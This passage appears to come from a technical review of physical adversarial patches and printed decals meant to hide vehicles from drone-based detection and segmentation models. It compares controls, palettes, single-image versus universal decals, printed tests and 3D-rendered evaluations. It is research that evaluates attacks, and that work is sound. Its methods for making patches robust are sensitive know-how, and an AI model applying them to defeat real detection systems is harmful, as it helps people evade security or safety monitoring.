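| Measured | 8 | 32.8 | 15.1% |
| Duller | 8 | 16.4 | 10.3% |
| More vivid | 8 | 47.7 | 14.6% |
| Most vivid | 8 | 58.6 | 14.2% |
| Fewest colours | 3 | 31.9 | 11.0% |
| Most colours | 32 | 33.7 | 12.6% |
| Random hues, A | 8 | 30.2 | 3.5% |
| Random hues, B | 8 | 32.8 | 11.3% |
| Random hues, C | 8 | 27.5 | 13.6% |

The most vivid palette was slightly more vivid than the evenly spaced colours, yet it worked about as well as the measured palette. The dullest palette worked worse. The number of colours showed no trend either. Changing the hues made the largest differences, so particular colours seem to matter more than how dull or how few they are. Nobody has explained why these printer colours work well against some models.

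The group trained each palette once, and repeated runs with the same settings typically differ by about two percentage points, so only the dullest palette and the worst random one clearly differ from the rest. The results are evidence against the idea that dull colours act as smoothing, but they do not show how smoothing affects the attack, because the group varied vividness and not fine detail.

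### What a plain square achieves

The group compared its decals with two size-matched controls, which cover the vehicle without an optimised pattern. These are the results for SegFormer-B0:

| Object on the vehicle | Success |
|---|---|
| Unoptimised reference design | 0.1% |
| Plain grey square | 8.2% |
| Level-4 decal with measured colours | 12.7% |
| Decal with free pixels | 26.5% |

The optimised decal did 12.6 percentage points better than the first control, its starting design, but only 4.5 points better than the second, a grey square. Shrestha and colleagues use the first comparison in their main results. It shows how much the optimisation improved the design, but the second comparison would be more useful to an attacker deciding whether a printed pattern is worth the effort.

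The reference design is such a weak attack partly because it can make the model more accurate. The model often outlined the box truck's large, plain body poorly, and adding the design increased the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by 0.15 on average. A grey square also increased it, by 0.09, so apparently any object on the roof gave the model more evidence of a vehicle.

The controls account for much of the attack's apparent success against the detectors. With the measured colours, FCOS lost 5.3% of vehicles to the optimised decal in a single run and 4.9% to the unoptimised design. The paper says the control accounts for between half and nine tenths of the attack's success against detectors, but its figures for Faster R-CNN imply a little over a third.

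Liang and colleagues argue that subtracting the control's failure rate can understate an attack's effect when the control itself causes many failures. In the CLIPSeg test with the prompt "a car", the control, an unoptimised design, made the model fail in 32.6% of cases, so the optimised decal could add failures only in the other 67.4%. Subtraction gives an effect of 10.8 percentage points. If the optimised decal also caused every failure that the control did, it fooled the model on 16% of the vehicles that were still detected with the control. They also point out that covering an object affects the most precise detectors most, because a tight box loses much of its overlap once a patch hides the object's centre, while a loose box can still pass the test.

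Earlier physical tests used different controls. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) compared optimised printed posters with a white poster and other unoptimised ones, and found that covering people with the unoptimised posters was not enough to fool FCOS. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) used a patch of random noise, and counted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the optimised patch. In Du and colleagues' tests on image files from a car park, random roof patches reduced the detector's object scores by 51%, compared with 88% for optimised ones. In their street images, the figures were 29% and 71%.

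### Decals fitted to a single image

The decals described so far are universal, meaning that one design has to work on every vehicle and from every viewpoint. To see how much this requirement weakens the attack, Shrestha and colleagues also trained a separate decal for each of 24 test images taken from almost directly above. They measured the share of the vehicle's pixels that the model stopped labelling as vehicle, both under the decal and elsewhere.

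| Decal | Success | Vehicle pixels lost under the decal | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, all constraints | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free pixels | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One image, all constraints | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One image, free pixels | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

When fitted to one image, constrained and free decals both succeeded every time, but success means only that the overlap falls below 50%. Free decals did more damage beyond the area they covered. They made the model lose nearly half of the vehicle outside the decal, while constrained ones made it lose about a quarter.

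The universal decals mostly affected the area they covered. Over the full test set, the constrained decal removed 11.1% of the vehicle pixels underneath it and 1.9% of those elsewhere. A map of which image areas supported the "vehicle" label also showed that the decal suppressed the evidence beneath it without drawing the model's attention away from other areas.

Requiring one design to work everywhere therefore seems to weaken the attack more than requiring it to be printable. The group found almost the same weak spread on the training images, so failure to generalise to new vehicles does not by itself explain the result. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of universality, because the single-image decals were also made without simulated printing or averaging over random views. All 24 images show pickups, and none shows the box truck.

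A decal fitted to one image is not a practical attack, because the attacker would need to know in advance exactly what the drone's picture would look like. Its success rate is therefore an upper bound. Digital attacks that compute a perturbation for one photograph have the same advantage, so comparing their success rates with those of a universal patch does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

### Printed decals on model cars

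For the physical test, the group printed the decal at a reduced scale in the measured colours, placed it in the cargo beds of two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. A model photographed from proportionally closer takes up as many pixels as a full-size vehicle, so the photographs imitate a drone's view of a real one. The set-up does not reproduce sunlight on real paintwork, the air between drone and vehicle, or the drone's movement.

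The group took 24 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph with the decal and one without. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height was within the simulated range. The vision model found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs, so the attack never succeeded.

The true success rate, p, could be above zero even though all 21 trials failed. The chance of 21 independent failures is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p is 13.3%, so the group reports 13.3% as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

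The bound is probably too tight, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera positions and pairs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. If each position counted as a single trial, the upper bound would be 35%.

Shrestha and colleagues compare their bound with a simulated success rate of 12.1% from nearly overhead, and conclude that the test cannot rule out equal success in print. They do not name the model behind the 12.1%, and the figure is not in any of their results tables. It does not match the simulated results for either RetinaNet, the model used in the physical test, or SegFormer-B0. In simulation, the decal fooled RetinaNet in 5.1% of cases, and in no more than 11% at any viewing angle. Its simulated success rate against SegFormer-B0 from nearly overhead was 28.9%.

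RetinaNet's 5.1% success rate in simulation makes the test even less informative. If the printed decal worked equally well, 21 failures in a row would still happen about a third of the time. The decal was much stronger against the segmentation models, but they could not be tested this way because SegFormer-B0 outlined the model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs.

The three excluded pairs were taken from closer than the simulated range. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of them, and in one of those two, the decal lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the threshold of 0.5. This agrees with the much higher simulated success at low heights, but one case is very weak evidence.

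### Full-size vehicles from the air

Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies as having similar results. One is by Woo and Lee, but its results for printed patches come from Du and colleagues, whose attack worked. The other is *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in which the attack did fail completely.

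Hartnett and colleagues fixed patches to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground and filmed them with a drone in the California desert. They could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. Du and colleagues, by contrast, lowered a detector's average score by 25 to 80% with printed roof patches on real cars. The two studies differed in almost every respect:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
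|---|---|---|
| Height of the camera | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Main printed patch | 1.2 × 0.8 m, on the roof | 1.2 × 1.2 m, on the roof |
| Images used to train the patch | The same street or car park | Public aerial and satellite images, and drone images from an earlier project |
| Random changes during training | Size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise | None, except size for one patch |
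| Smoothness penalty | Total variation | None reported |
| Goal | Lower the car's own score | Cause false detections and hide nearby objects |

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. They trained one patch to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, equivalent to a width of 48 metres. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that. In a test on image files, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. Randomly resizing one patch during training, to between half and double its size, did not noticeably help.

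If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the one in the decal simulation, the detail formula gives a rough estimate of 11 centimetres per pixel at 122 metres. The printed patch would then be only about 11 pixels wide, with 15 texels per pixel for the 160-pixel design and 30 for the 320-pixel one. Close-up phone photographs of two printed patches did cause false detections, so the printing had not destroyed the patterns.

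The digital patches were effective. On one set of aerial images, the larger trained patch reduced the detector's average precision from 0.45 to zero, while an untrained patch of the same size reduced it to 0.27. But the studies do not show whether smoothing would have made Hartnett's patches effective in physical tests, since Du and colleagues also flew lower and trained their patches on the places they attacked. Du and colleagues also measured the fall in a car's score, whereas Hartnett and colleagues measured outright errors.

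### One patch seen from many viewpoints

Filming a patch from every possible position is slow, and a simulated city may not resemble the place where an attack would happen. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) therefore reconstructed real scenes in 3D from ordinary photographs, attached a finished patch to an object in the reconstruction, and rendered it from thousands of positions.

To check the method, they printed patches for objects in seven real scenes, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. The table shows how often the printed patches made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label, alongside two predictions of that rate from rendered images. The flat overlay is the usual shortcut of warping a patch and pasting it onto a picture.

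| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Reconstructed scene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% overall agreement for their reconstructions, but this figure compares only average success rates. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. It was much more accurate than the flat overlay at close range and steep angles, where the overlay predicted frequent success for a patch that almost never worked.

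Distance and angle do not fully determine whether a printed patch works. At angles over 45 degrees, patches almost always failed within 1 metre but succeeded in two thirds of photographs taken between 1 and 3 metres. The two groups of photographs may show different objects, in which case any single success rate would depend heavily on the choice of scenes.

They then rendered patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Success was usually highest near the view used to train the patch and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, it fell faster, and by different amounts in different directions, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

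The rendered tests also compared common ways of making a patch robust. Patches trained without Expectation over Transformation, which randomly varies the view during training, worked almost only near the original view. Random changes in perspective, rotation, position and size made the biggest difference. Training only with blur, noise and compression left success close to zero in most positions, so a patch that withstands blurring won't necessarily work from a different viewpoint.

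The total variation penalty, which encourages smoothness, had a modest effect. Patches trained with larger weights, up to 5.0, did slightly better near the training distance but worked over almost the same range of positions. Woo and Lee, whose aerial patches shrank much more in the image, found a far larger benefit from smoothing. Yuan and Zhang's default training also included random views, which already discourage detail that the camera would lose, so the penalty may have added little.

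The non-printability score had no consistent effect on attack success. It was unlikely to help in this comparison because the patches were rendered in their digital colours rather than printed.
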